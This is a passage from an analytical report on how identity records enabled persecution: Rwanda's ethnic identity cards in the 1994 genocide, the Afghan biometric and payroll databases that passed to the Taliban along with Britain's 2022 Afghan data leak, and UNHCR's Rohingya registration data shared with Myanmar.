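In the countryside, the killers often knew their victims. On 18 June, Renzaho said on the radio that striking the ethnic entry from the cards would be useless, because officials could consult the population registers and Rwandans knew their neighbours well enough to tell who was who. If he was right, Habyarimana's reform would have saved few people in their home communes unless the government had also removed ethnicity from the registers and census sheets. But the registers were of little use to a militiaman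 who stopped a stranger far from home, so the reform could have saved Tutsi who were trying to flee or lived in towns.

The timing of the massacres also limits how much of the killing the cards can explain. The killing in Ruhengeri was almost over by 15 April, and most of the large massacres across the country took place before May. The most detailed radio instructions date from May and June, when the killers were mainly hunting scattered survivors. The broadcasts are weaker evidence of how most victims died than their number might suggest, although the Gikondo massacre shows that gendarmes were already checking cards in the first days.

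But neighbours' knowledge of each other's ethnicity depended partly on the records. For decades clerks had entered ethnicity at birth, teachers had made Tutsi pupils stand, and mayors had corrected the cards of people who tried to change it. These practices made the distinction more public and more permanent. Claudette's neighbours had to investigate because a move and a new card had obscured her family's origins. Without the state's record-keeping, the origins of many more families might have been unclear.

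As with the Dutch registers, the effect of the cards is hard to measure, because every commune issued the same ones. Researchers could learn more by comparing Tutsi who had Hutu papers with Tutsi who did not, separately for those who lived in their home communes and those who had moved. If the cards mattered mainly among strangers, Hutu papers should have improved the chances of survival far more for people who had moved than for people who had stayed.

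### The records after 1994

After the RPF won the war in July 1994, the new government replaced the identity cards with a model that did not mention ethnicity. *“Mundane Sights” of Power* (2016) counts identity cards among several tools of everyday surveillance that the Rwandan state kept and reworked after the genocide, despite their part in it.

The government also restricted public discussion of ethnicity. *Post-genocide identity politics in Rwanda* (Hintjens, 2008) reports that a 2003 law created offences such as "divisionism" and "ethnic ideology", and that the authorities used these accusations against journalists, human rights groups and political opponents. Removing the ethnic entry from identity cards meant that anyone who later stopped people at a roadblock could not use the cards to sort them by ethnicity. But it did not make the state less powerful, and a ban on ethnic categories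 can also make it harder to show that a government favours one group, a fear already expressed in the 1957 manifesto.

The old records have since helped researchers estimate the death toll. Most scholarly estimates of the number of Tutsi killed range from 500,000 to 662,000, while Piton gives a total of 800,000 to a million victims. The toll is uncertain partly because nobody knows exactly how many Tutsi lived in Rwanda before the genocide. Researchers can subtract the survivors from the earlier population, but the census of August 1991 clearly understated the Tutsi share, which makes the result too low. The economist Marijke Verpoorten therefore used population figures from the local administration in a 2005 study of deaths in Gikongoro province. These figures are also flawed, because they count Tutsi with Hutu papers as Hutu.

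Survivors have also used their cards as evidence in court. Eulade Rwigema, a farmer whose wife and two daughters died in the massacre at Kabarondo's church on 13 April 1994, testified at the same Paris appeal as Ryaka. Ngenzi had denied knowing another survivor the day before, and Rwigema wanted to make sure he could not say the same again. He took out his old identity card, which he had kept in his pocket and had laminated. It was dated 21 April 1993 and bore Ngenzi's signature. Rwigema said he had been persecuted because of this document, and he was visibly anxious about handing it over until the presiding judge promised to return it. The judges and jurors passed it round, then handed it to Ngenzi. The court upheld the life sentences of both mayors.

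## Biometric and payroll systems left in Afghanistan in 2021

When the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, the Afghan government and its foreign backers had recorded the fingerprints and irises of several million people. The Taliban, an Islamist movement that had ruled Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001, had since fought that government and the American-led forces behind it, so its fighters had reason to look for anyone who had worked for either. Fingerprints and irises are much harder to swap than the identity cards used in Rwanda, where a Tutsi with a Hutu card could hope to get through a roadblock if nobody there knew them.

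Two days after Kabul fell, The Intercept (2021) reported that the Taliban had seized American handheld devices that read fingerprints and irises. News reports soon confused these devices with the American database behind them and with several Afghan systems that stored different data in different buildings. The Taliban almost certainly obtained some of these systems but may never have been able to use others.

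### Six systems

The fullest survey is Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published in March 2022. The organisation asked funders and contractors how they had protected the data, but only one company replied, and it did not want its reply published. Much of what is known about what happened to the systems therefore comes from former officials and contractors, many of them anonymous. The Associated Press's *High-tech US-made Afghanistan databases fall into Taliban's hands* (2021) adds several of their accounts.

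| System | Who paid | What it held | Where | Did the Taliban get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military database (ABIS) | US Defense Department | Biometrics of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | Remote US military servers, with extracts on handheld readers | Some readers, but apparently not the central database |
| Afghan police database (AABIS) | Afghan government, with US support | About 8.5 million biometric records | Interior and Defence ministries | US officials say they wiped it |
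| Army and police payroll (APPS) | US Defense Department | 500,000 to 700,000 people, at least 40 fields each | Interior and Defence ministries | Disputed |
| Electronic identity card (e-Tazkira) | United States, European Union, World Bank and others | Ethnicity, religion, profession, biometrics | Ministry offices in Kabul and seven regions had access | Very probably |
| Supreme Court payroll | Possibly the European Union | Judges' families, addresses, cars, biometrics | Probably the court's headquarters | Judges believe so |
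| Intelligence service payroll | United States | Detailed staff records, biometrics | The service's Kabul headquarters | Probably, but unverified |

The Pentagon set up the Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS) in 2004 to identify people in Afghanistan and Iraq who might pose a security risk. According to the National Security Archive (2021), collection in Afghanistan began in earnest in 2006. Soldiers enrolled detainees, who could not refuse, and villagers who volunteered, so that fingerprints found on bombs could be matched to names. They also enrolled Afghans who applied for work on American bases or had jobs on American-funded projects. Guards could use these records to confirm an interpreter's identity at the gate, but the same records also identified the interpreter as someone who worked for the Americans.

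A US military guide told commanders to enrol everyone living in their area and to note each person's home, work and tribe. The journalist Annie Jacobsen has written that the target was 80 percent of the population, or about 25 million people. That is roughly ten times the number of Afghan records ABIS is known to contain.

The Afghan government modelled its own database, AABIS, on the American one and formally established it in late 2009 with help from the FBI. It was originally meant to keep criminals and Taliban infiltrators out of the army and police. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2021 that officials also used it to check applicants for government jobs, passports, driving licences and the college entrance exam. The database therefore came to cover many civilians with no connection to the security forces.

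The Afghan Personnel and Pay System (APPS) was the most detailed of the six systems. The United States began paying for it in 2016 to stop commanders from collecting wages for nonexistent "ghost soldiers". Each profile had at least forty fields, including the person's career, father, uncles and grandfathers, and the two tribal elders who had vouched for them. One police recruitment form asked for the applicant's favourite fruit and vegetable. People who had worked on the system told MIT Technology Review that it kept records from the day of enlistment, even after someone left the service, and had no policy for deleting them, even in the event of a Taliban takeover. They put the total at about half a million records, while a former security official told the Associated Press that the system covered more than 700,000 people going back forty years.

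Paying the police did not require so much information. An earlier police payroll, run by the United Nations Development Programme from 2007, held names, ranks, bank details and the names of fathers and grandfathers, but no biometrics. Fingerprints could show more reliably than bank accounts that two names belonged to one person. But the names of uncles and tribal elders gave a hostile successor a list of people to question about anyone in hiding.

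The e-Tazkira is an electronic version of the *tazkira*, the Afghan identity document. The government began the project in 2010 and hired the company Grand Technology Resources to build and run it. Its database recorded ethnicity, tribe, religion, first language and profession alongside fingerprints, a photograph and an iris scan. Disputes over the ethnic and religious entries delayed the card for most of a decade, partly because critics feared the entries would expose minorities to persecution. The statistics agency that ran the project controlled biometric data on about nine million Afghans by the time the government fell.

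The Supreme Court's payroll covered far fewer people, but it listed judges' current addresses, their relatives, and the colours and number plates of their cars. The intelligence service, the National Directorate of Security, had a similarly detailed payroll. The CIA had established the service after 2001, and the United States paid its entire budget.

Another database contained fingerprints and face and iris scans of 420,000 civil servants, and a finance system had extensive details on foreign contractors. The former head of the civil service commission told the Associated Press that the Taliban had inherited the civil service records, which the previous government had planned to merge with the e-Tazkira.

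### The handheld readers

Most of the captured devices were HIIDE (Handheld Interagency Identity Detection Equipment) readers. Soldiers normally used them to send new scans to the Pentagon's classified database and to download shorter watch lists. The experts MIT Technology Review consulted therefore thought a captured reader would give only limited access to the full database.

Two members of the US military told Human Rights Watch that older biometric readers stored much of their data on an internal drive, and that newer ones relied more on the internet but still stored profiles of people working on American projects in the area. Either model could contain several thousand profiles, including the American agency that employed each person. Although this was a tiny share of the central database, a reader from a particular base could help the Taliban search door to door for people who had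 worked there.

A former special operations official told The Intercept that the Taliban did not have the equipment to use the data but that Pakistan's intelligence service did. German researchers later showed that the Taliban might not need such help. In 2022 members of the Chaos Computer Club, Europe's largest hackers' association, bought six used American readers online, two HIIDE devices and four of a related type, SEEK II. *CCC captures U.S. military biometrics database* (linus, 2022), published on the club's website, reports that none of the storage was encrypted and that a well-documented standard password was enough to open it.

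One of the SEEK II readers contained the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq. Schuetze and Krolik (2022), in *For Sale on eBay*, report that the device cost $68 and that soldiers had last used it near Kandahar in the summer of 2012. Many of the people were known terrorists or wanted, but others appeared to have worked with the US government or simply been stopped at a checkpoint.

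This purchase is strong evidence that at least some readers were insecure, though it does not show that the Taliban extracted any data from the ones they captured. The data were also ten years old, but age matters much less for fingerprints than for addresses.

The club warned the manufacturer, the Pentagon and the German army. The Germans acknowledged the message, the Pentagon referred the club to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer did nothing. Two and a half months later the researchers could order another reader. Gizmodo reported that a Pentagon spokesman said he could not confirm the data were authentic and gave an address in Virginia for returning the device.

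### Warnings before the collapse

The Taliban were checking fingerprints years before they took Kabul. In 2016 insurgents stopped a bus on its way to Kunduz and took 200 passengers hostage. They killed twelve, including soldiers returning to base after visiting their families. Witnesses told the police that the attackers had used some kind of fingerprint scanner. Human Rights Watch cites press reports of similar checks in 2016 and 2017, and every Afghan it interviewed mentioned them.

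It is unclear how the scanner identified soldiers. American and Afghan officials denied that a stolen reader could search a large database. A professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School suggested that Taliban sympathisers in Kabul might have supplied a copy of military personnel records, which the attackers could compare with the passengers' fingerprints. If so, the Taliban had obtained part of a government database five years before they took power.

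Registering to vote could also put people in danger. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* describes checks for voter registration stickers and threats to kill anyone found carrying one. The electoral commission later used fingerprints and photographs to prevent people from voting twice, and its German supplier registered 1.9 million votes this way in the 2019 presidential election. The supplier kept those biometric records, according to the Associated Press, but 5,000 handheld devices from the 2018 parliamentary election had gone missing.

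Some Afghans tried to protect themselves by giving false information. A former deputy commander in the armed forces told Human Rights Watch that he had registered for the e-Tazkira as a farmer because people had known for years that the Taliban could obtain the records. Five of the six judges Human Rights Watch interviewed had also concealed their profession. Aziz Rafiee, a trained engineer who runs an Afghan civil society organisation, had said he was a student when he applied for an earlier paper card.

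Comparing an identity record with an employer's payroll can expose a false occupation. Many of the systems stored fingerprints, so a search for matching prints could reveal that someone registered as a farmer had drawn an officer's salary. The previous government's difficulty in connecting its databases may therefore have protected people. An American audit in August 2019 found that, after $38 million of spending, APPS was still not directly connected to other government systems, and only a number linked its personnel files to biometric records. Human Rights Watch dates their integration to early 2021, a few months before the government collapsed.

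Officials had also received warnings. In 2007, a member of the US military warned that a similar database in Iraq would become "a hit list if it gets in the wrong hands". In 2015, a technical review of the e-Tazkira ordered by President Ashraf Ghani found weaknesses in data security and storage. Human Rights Watch asked the American, European and World Bank funders what risks they had assessed before paying for the Afghan systems, but received no substantive answer.

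### What happened to the databases when Kabul fell

William Graves, the chief engineer of the Pentagon's biometrics project office, told the Associated Press in September 2021 that the entire AABIS database had been erased with military-grade software before the American withdrawal. Graves was in a position to know, but the Pentagon had an interest in reassuring people. Human Rights Watch wrote six months later that nobody knew whether the Taliban had access.

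A British volunteer with no connection to the Pentagon later gave a similar account. She helped Afghans apply for resettlement and had contacts in several former Afghan units. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), where she appears as Person A, she said that the main biometric database was taken down as Kabul fell. She did not explain how she knew, and she had no background in the armed forces or in Afghanistan before 2021.

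There are at least three accounts of what happened to APPS. An unnamed former official told a journalist that the Taliban had access to it. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban did not, citing technology officers in both ministries and a senior employee of Netlinks, the Afghan company that managed the system. These sources said that ministry staff lost access a week before Kabul fell, and they believed the US government had taken the servers out of the country. Person A also said the payroll records were gone, but she thought someone had deleted them remotely about three weeks after the city fell.

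In both of the last two accounts, the Taliban did not keep the payroll, but the dates on which they lost it differ by about a month. The difference matters because three weeks would have been long enough to copy the records. The adviser's account was second-hand. If it is correct, the United States cut off its ally's payroll system while the Afghan army was still fighting.

The Taliban's treatment of technicians suggests that they needed help to run the systems. A contractor who had worked on the army and police payroll told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues had received calls summoning them to the Defence Ministry. He went into hiding. Someone familiar with one of the six systems told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had detained two senior employees to make their company keep the system running, and that the company had refused. Many of the people who understood the Afghan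 systems had fled or were afraid to come to work, whereas the occupiers of the Netherlands had kept the staff of the population registers in their jobs.

The fate of the other payrolls is less disputed. A former official told *New Scientist* that the intelligence service had left its equipment behind in the rush to leave and that the Taliban had "everything". But another former security official told the Associated Press that the service's twenty years of intercepted phone and internet data had been wiped. Both could be right if staff erased the intercepts but left personnel files. Judges thought the servers for their payroll were still in the Supreme Court's headquarters. One said the Taliban had called in his court administrator and ordered him to hand over the password to a separate system of criminal cases.

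Much of the state's information was also in ordinary files. *The Independent Policy Review* (Rimmer, 2025), a study for the British government, reports that Afghan units burned papers and tried to destroy computers, but that the Taliban acquired pension and service records when they took over the ministries. The Taliban also acquired the accounts of soldiers paid through Kabul Bank and the medical records of those treated in military hospitals. Deleting APPS would still have left them several other ways to identify former soldiers.

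### Evidence that the Taliban used the records

The strongest evidence concerns personnel files, not biometrics. Rimmer cites a November 2021 Human Rights Watch investigation, based on 67 interviews with witnesses, which found that the Taliban had used employment records left by the former government to identify security personnel for arrest and execution. Human Rights Watch documented the killing or enforced disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces between 15 August and 31 October. Rimmer gives a figure of more than 100 from the same investigation. Neither figure separates victims the Taliban found through records from those they found through informers or neighbours.

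The most direct account of a biometric search comes from a former military commander, who said the Taliban stormed his house at night in early November 2021 and held him for twelve days. They took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with a HIIDE reader, which he recognised from his training. They told him they were checking whether he had been in the military and would kill him if they confirmed it. They found no match and released him.

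His account shows that the Taliban had at least one working reader and were willing to use it to decide whether someone should die. It also suggests that they lacked the most important data. Human Rights Watch describes AABIS as containing the biometrics of former soldiers and police, so a search of the complete database should have found a commander. The failed match fits Graves's claim that the Pentagon had wiped the database, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the reader was searching only the few thousand profiles in its own memory. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* notes that the case could mean that misuse had been prevented.

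The same commander had seen Taliban fighters at checkpoints comparing people's names and faces with lists and photographs of former soldiers and police. Such lists must have come from some record, but it could have been an ordinary personnel file. Fighters could use them without a scanner, much as Rwandan militiamen used death lists.

All six judges thought the Taliban were using the court payroll to find them or their colleagues. One of them, known for her work against domestic violence, said Taliban fighters had come to her home on the night they took her city, then gone to her mother's. Her mother lived apart from her father, and the judge said only the Supreme Court system had those details. But neighbours or relatives could also have known the address. The fighters would have had only hours to find the record, which makes a database a less likely source unless someone inside the court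 had already passed the record on.

The judges also shared a message about a colleague in Bamiyan whom Taliban officials had arrested at a passport office in December 2021. He was trying to renew his passport so he could leave, and members of the judges' online group said his fingerprints had helped to identify him. If this second-hand report is accurate, it is the only known case since the takeover in which a biometric match exposed someone. The match may have come from a database other than the court payroll's, because civil servants and passport applicants had given their fingerprints to other agencies too.

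The broadest claim of Taliban access is also the least reliable. On 21 August 2021, six days after Kabul fell, a Taliban brigade commander named Nawazuddin Haqqani told the American outlet Zenger News that his unit was using handheld scanners to access the Interior Ministry's database and other national systems. He said it was gathering data on journalists and "so-called human rights people", who would not be spared. Haqqani had good reason to exaggerate, since people who believed him would be afraid to resist or to pass a checkpoint. If his unit had such access in August, it is hard to explain why other Taliban fighters could not identify an army commander in November.

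### Killings of former officials

The Taliban announced a general amnesty for former officials and soldiers after taking power. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan's *Impunity prevails for human rights violations against former government officials* (2023) reports at least 800 violations against them between 15 August 2021 and 30 June 2023, including torture, arbitrary arrest and enforced disappearance. At least 218 were extrajudicial killings, according to ABC 17 News' *Taliban carried out hundreds of extrajudicial killings after seizing power, UN says*. Former soldiers, police and intelligence officers were among the most frequent victims.

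These figures are minimums, because the Taliban have suppressed the press and families may be afraid to report a death. They show that the Taliban abused people on whom they had inherited extensive files. But the UN counted victims by their former affiliation, and its figures do not show how the killers found them. No one has published a total for deaths that resulted from a database search.

Most of the violations took place in the first months after the takeover, when the Taliban would have had the most trouble operating unfamiliar databases. Local knowledge and paper files therefore probably account for more of the early killings than biometric searches do. The later decline could mean that the databases were of little use, that the people at greatest risk had fled or learned to hide, or that Taliban leaders had turned their attention to active opponents. The killings have continued. The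 Afghan human rights organisation Rawadari, which Rimmer cites, documented 83 killings of former government employees or their relatives in 2023 and 91 in 2024.

### The British leak

In February 2022 an official at the British Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside government. It appeared to list about 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain because they had worked with British forces, but it also contained another 33,000 hidden lines of data, covering about 18,800 applicants and members of their families. AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026) notes that the ministry wanted help checking who was eligible, partly because it had lost access to Afghan employment records.

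The ministry learned of the leak only in August 2023, when someone posted details of several applicants in a Facebook group and claimed to have the whole file. Person A recognised two of the cases and raised the alarm. She advised the families she was helping that they should move house and change their phone numbers, because she thought their addresses and numbers were the details most likely to let the Taliban trace them. She told them only that someone's phone might have been compromised.

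The following month the government obtained a superinjunction, a court order that prohibited anyone from reporting the leak or the order itself. It then created a secret scheme to relocate people on the list whom it considered at high risk but who did not qualify under the existing programme. By July 2025 it had spent about £400 million on the scheme.

Nobody has shown that the Taliban have the spreadsheet, so this is a leak but only a possible capture. The leak led the British government to ask how much another list adds to the danger if a persecutor already has others. The same question applies to every captured database.

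### The Rimmer review

Early in 2025 the government asked Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of Defence Intelligence, to reassess the risk. He interviewed officials, aid workers, academics and resettled Afghans, and looked at samples of the leaked data. He assessed how much the danger applicants already faced would increase if the Taliban obtained the spreadsheet, and did not suggest that Afghanistan was safe.

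Rimmer thought the leaked data probably made little difference. He found little evidence that the Taliban were still conducting a campaign of retribution in spring 2025, and thought they were now more interested in people who threatened their rule. If they did want revenge, they could already identify their targets from the records they had inherited. Neighbours also tended to know who had worked for foreigners or the old government. He thought the leaked data would be a "piece of a puzzle", but was highly unlikely to be the decisive one.

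Because of the review, the High Court (2025) lifted the superinjunction in July 2025 and the government closed the secret relocation scheme. In his statement to Parliament, the defence secretary, John Healey, relied on the Taliban's capture of Afghan government files in 2021 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That capture had become a reason for Britain to do less for people whose details it had leaked in 2022.

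Human Rights Watch had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same capture, and wanted countries to treat the Taliban's control of biometric systems as an extra risk when they considered Afghan asylum claims. The two positions are compatible, because a further leak can add little to the danger for someone already at great risk. But someone who accepts Rimmer's argument about the inherited data should worry more about the people in it, whether or not the leak included them.

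### Problems with the argument about inherited data

Rimmer wrote that all the biometric details held by the former government were believed to have passed to the Taliban in August 2021. He called this the most critical point, then described AABIS and APPS. His published review cites MIT Technology Review's article for both descriptions. The article shows what the systems contained, but it appeared only two weeks after Kabul fell and could not establish what became of them. Rimmer's published review does not mention Graves's statement, made a week after the article, that the Pentagon had wiped AABIS, or the adviser's report that the APPS servers were gone. Rimmer also prepared a longer secret version, which may have contained better evidence.

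Person A told the Defence Committee that the deletions made the British leak more valuable to the Taliban. She said the Taliban had only "bits and pieces" of the old records, which took them two years to put together, and that the leaked spreadsheet could at least confirm their suspicions. Rimmer also accepted that confirming someone's link with foreign forces could put them at greater risk, but Rimmer and Person A disagreed about how often the Taliban would still need that confirmation.

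Rimmer's argument does not depend entirely on the biometric systems, because pension files, bank accounts and hospital records would identify many former soldiers even if AABIS and APPS were empty. The argument is weaker for people who worked for foreign forces and were never on an Afghan government payroll. In the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the MP Calvin Bailey asked whether Rimmer had considered groups such as drivers, mechanics and locally employed civilians. Rimmer replied that the Taliban had a lot of information about people who had supported the allies, but that a detailed assessment of each group was outside his terms of reference.

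The spreadsheet was also newer than the files the Taliban had inherited. A payroll might show that someone had been a sergeant in 2018 and give an old address, but an application submitted after the takeover could include a phone number or address the applicant still used. As with the Dutch registers, current contact details may be more useful to the police than further proof of someone's identity.

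Rimmer deliberately did not put a percentage on "unlikely", so the total number of people who might be harmed is unclear. For example, if the leak raised 10,000 people's risk of being killed by one percentage point each, it would cause about a hundred deaths, even though any one person on the list would be very unlikely to die because of it.

Most of the applicants had failed to qualify for relocation, and Rimmer thought that neighbours would know if someone had falsely claimed a military role. But some of the refusals were mistakes. The ministry later overturned 884 refusals of former members of the Triples, two Afghan specialist units that had worked closely with British special forces. According to the Defence Committee's report, quoted by EIN, the earlier decisions "could not be treated as reliable". The original caseworkers had not had access to British payment records, which would have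 been dangerous in Taliban hands but could have shown who had served and helped these men leave the country.

### Testimony against the review

Person A also told Rimmer that a Taliban unit called Yarmouk 60 was hunting Afghans who had worked with Britain. Rimmer took the claim seriously enough to tell ministers that he might be wrong and to seek corroboration, but he found none. He told the committee in April 2026 that nobody else he interviewed had described an organised campaign. The superinjunction prevented him from discussing the leak with some of the people he questioned.

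After the leak became public, the charity Refugee Legal Support and academics at York and Lancaster universities surveyed 350 Afghans. Of these, 231 said the Ministry of Defence had told them that their data had leaked. Lancaster University's *Ministry of Defence Afghan data leak* reports that 200 of the 231, or 87 percent, described risks to themselves or threats to their families. Forty-nine said that relatives or colleagues had been killed because of the leak, according to Arab News' *Dozens of Afghans say colleagues, relatives killed after UK data breach*.

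The survey is good evidence that people on the list were frightened and that many had received threats, but weaker evidence that the leak caused the deaths. A family can know that Taliban fighters killed a relative without knowing what led the fighters to the house. Several people may also have reported the same death, since the question included colleagues. Those who had suffered most may have been the most likely to answer.

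The same problem affects individual testimony. In Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026), a former interpreter said that the Taliban had killed his brother, destroyed his house and shot his wife, leaving her disabled, and that searches had followed the leak. His family would have been in danger even without the leaked spreadsheet, so the timing of the searches does not show what prompted them.

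A better test would compare people who applied to the British scheme shortly before the file was sent with similar people who applied shortly afterwards and so were not in it. If the Taliban had obtained and used the file, threats and killings should have been more common among the earlier applicants. Researchers would have to include applicants who had since moved to Britain, because the government gave priority to people in the file and so removed some of them from danger.

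The Defence Committee published its conclusions in *Shifting heaven and earth? (2026)* on 30 July. According to AfghanEvac, an American group that supports Afghan resettlement, the committee found Rimmer's review coherent, independent and a fair reflection of the evidence he had received. But the committee had heard from a wider range of witnesses who described continuing or increasing attacks on Afghans associated with Britain, and it declined to treat the review as conclusive on risk. It also did not determine whether the Taliban had used the leaked data.

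### Records and surveillance under the Taliban

The Taliban have also collected new information. Within two weeks of the takeover, Kabul residents reported that fighters were going door to door to "register" people who had worked for the government or on foreign-funded projects. This resembles the Dutch registration of 1941 and the German registration of Roma in 1938, in which the authorities added a new list to the records they had inherited. Such a search could reach people who had never been in the old databases or whose files had been deleted in time.

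Resettled Afghans told Rimmer that house searches in Kabul increased significantly in 2025 as the Taliban looked for evidence of active resistance. They also said social media was one of the Taliban's main ways of identifying people who had held particular roles. Person A said the Taliban could locate a phone to within metres using equipment left by the former intelligence service. Her claim is hard to check, but it would explain why she considered the phone numbers in the British spreadsheet so dangerous.

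The inherited identity system is useful to the Taliban even without a campaign of revenge, because they now run the offices that issue the documents Afghans need. Someone in hiding can avoid checkpoints for a long time but may eventually need a passport or a driving licence.

Leaving the country is the most difficult case. As of June 2026, about 3,700 people whom Britain had accepted for relocation were thought to still be in Afghanistan. The British government had announced in April that it would no longer help them leave, and that they should normally reach a third country on their own within twelve months. Those without a valid passport would have to apply to the Taliban for one, as the judge in Bamiyan had tried to do.

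## Myanmar: refugee data passed to the state people fled, and civilian records inherited by a junta

In Myanmar, some of the most sensitive records came from organisations outside the state, whereas the Afghan state ran most of the Afghan systems, though foreign donors paid for many of them. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, collected data on Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and the Bangladeshi government passed much of it to Myanmar. The Norwegian phone company Telenor gave customer data to the junta that seized power on 1 February 2021, then sold its Myanmar business to a company with links to the military. The junta also inherited the household lists and identity papers of ordinary citizens.

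### Registration in the Bangladeshi camps

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in western Myanmar. Myanmar effectively denies them citizenship under a 1982 law. Since 2016, more than 800,000 have fled or been driven across the border. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that they had been victims of genocide, as the Swedish newspaper Flamman reports in *Telenor lämnade Myanmar*.

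Bangladesh registered the new arrivals itself in 2017 and took their biometrics. That November it agreed with Myanmar on a procedure for sending them back. Bangladesh would vet the refugees and pass on their details, and Myanmar would decide who was eligible to return. But the 2017 registration lacked much of the detail needed for this, such as where people came from and who belonged to which family. In January 2018 Bangladesh signed a data-sharing agreement with UNHCR, and in June the two began a joint registration.

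UNHCR staff asked about each family, its place of origin and its relatives abroad, and took photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. Bangladesh then gave everyone over twelve a Smart Card, which they needed for food, health care and other services. The card carried a written commitment that its holder should be protected from forced return.

By early 2021 Bangladesh had sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data for each person. UNHCR said it had no part in drawing up these lists, but acknowledged that those sent from 2019 onwards used data from the joint registration, including images of thumbprints.

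### What the refugees were told

Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees between September 2020 and March 2021 for *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), along with 20 aid workers, journalists and others who had followed the registration. Twenty-three of the refugees said they had thought the registration was only a headcount and a way to get the card. One remembered a UNHCR officer asking whether Myanmar could have his data. Another noticed that someone had marked "yes" on his receipt in a box about sharing data with Myanmar, although nobody had asked him. The receipts were in English, which only three of the 24 could read.

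UNHCR gave a very different account in its *News comment* (2021), published the same day. It said staff had asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar and had confirmed each family's answer at least twice before taking signatures. It also said counsellors had explained in the refugees' own languages that anyone who refused would get the same help as everyone else.

The interviews cannot show how often staff failed to ask the question. Twenty-one of the 24 refugees had learned that Myanmar had approved them for return, and had hidden in other camps. They had more reason than most refugees to resent the registration, and they were recalling events from about two years earlier.

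But UNHCR's public statements support part of their account. In November 2018, while refugees were protesting against the registration, a UNHCR official told Reuters that it was "not linked to repatriation". The agency later said Reuters had left out the context. On a Rohingya radio programme that September, another official said that Bangladesh would give Myanmar limited information, but did not say that Myanmar would use it to decide who could return.

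UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that the vast majority had agreed, but did not say how many had refused. That figure would help show whether officers had asked families for consent, especially if it were broken down by registration officer. If a tenth of families refused at one desk and none at the next, the second officer was probably not asking.

### Consent when aid depends on registering

The man who remembered the question told the researchers, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card." According to UNHCR, he would have received the card even if he had refused, but he did not know that and could have found out only by risking his access to aid.

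Suppose a mother objects to Myanmar having her children's details, but thinks the family has a one-in-twenty chance of losing its rations if she refuses. The danger from agreeing is uncertain and may be years away, but without rations the family would go hungry within days. She may well agree, and her form will look the same as that of a neighbour who wants to go home. A high consent rate is therefore poor evidence of how many refugees were willing to share their data.

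UNHCR's own rules say consent is valid only if people have a genuine choice and can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. Its repatriation handbook warns staff never to link registration directly with registration for return, because refugees may think they need one to get the other. UNHCR argued that this rule did not apply to checks on who was eligible to return. In *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, the researcher Zara Rahman recalls warning in 2017 that refugees might believe their aid depended on giving biometric data, and that the data would be almost impossible to get rid of.

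Myanmar may still have received the details of families that refused, because Bangladesh had its own 2017 registration. Bangladesh's foreign minister later said it had sent data on 829,036 people, which is about 94 percent of the 880,000 refugees UNHCR counted in 2021. The comparison is rough because the camp population changed and the earliest lists did not use the joint data. Still, if many families refused, Bangladesh probably sent some of their details anyway.

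UNHCR's newer terms rely less on consent. UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* for refugees in Bangladesh cites the agency's mandate as the basis for processing their data, and warns that objecting may in some circumstances lead to deregistration and the loss of aid. In 2025, about 400 refugee families who declined a biometric check were missing from the list for food and cooking fuel, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugee families off food aid list*. Relying on the mandate is arguably more honest than asking for consent that people cannot realistically withhold, but it makes the consequences of refusing even worse.

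More Bangladeshi officials are due to get access to the refugees' data in 2026, through a new government database that the foreign and home ministries, the passport department, the telecoms regulator and the Election Commission can consult. The commission wants to keep refugees off the voter roll, and was still waiting for access in August 2025, according to bdnews24's *EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'* (2025).

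UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* reports Bangladesh's assurance that it will not pass the data on to Myanmar. The privacy notice says the 2018 agreement commits both parties not to share a refugee's details with Myanmar unless UNHCR considers conditions suitable for return and the refugee has chosen to go. That commitment is hard to reconcile with the lists Bangladesh sent after signing the agreement, when UNHCR considered return unsafe. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it could not share the agreement without Bangladesh's permission.

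### What Myanmar did with the refugee lists

By January 2026 Myanmar had checked 354,751 of the people on the lists and recognised 253,964 of them as former residents, according to Burma News International's *Bangladesh shares data of over 829,000 Rohingya with Myanmar for repatriation*. It had not recognised the other 100,800 or so. For stateless refugees, rejection by the country they fled may be as dangerous as being found by it, because it could prevent them from ever going home.

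UNHCR's best argument for the registration was that most Rohingya have no papers to prove they come from Myanmar, so a record of their former homes could support their right to return. Many refugees wanted to go back once it was safe.

Bangladesh had forced Rohingya to return in the 1970s and 1990s, so their fear of the lists was reasonable. In November 2018 an aid worker saw camp leaders try and fail to put the first approved group on buses. One man who had been approved knew that Myanmar also listed him as a suspected member of a Rohingya armed group, and he thought the approval might be a trap. But by June 2021 Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to return under the new procedure, and UNHCR said its monitoring had found no harm. Human Rights Watch documented threats and families in hiding, but no arrest in Myanmar based on the shared data.

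After the coup, a military government held the lists. The refugee who had agreed to share his data said he had assumed it would be shared only when a safe return was possible, and that he would be very worried about the army having it.

### Citizens' records under the junta

When the army overthrew the elected government, it inherited household lists, paper identity records, registered SIM cards and plans for an electronic identity system. The Myanmar Internet Project, in a text published by the free-expression network IFEX, says the junta has built on surveillance mechanisms from the civilian period.

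These records were in poor condition. The United Nations counted Burma among the countries with a population register in 1967, but the news magazine Frontier Myanmar writes that the country never had a reliable central one. It describes the lack of such a register as one of the few protections activists had after the coup. With care and luck, they could avoid household checks or live under another identity.

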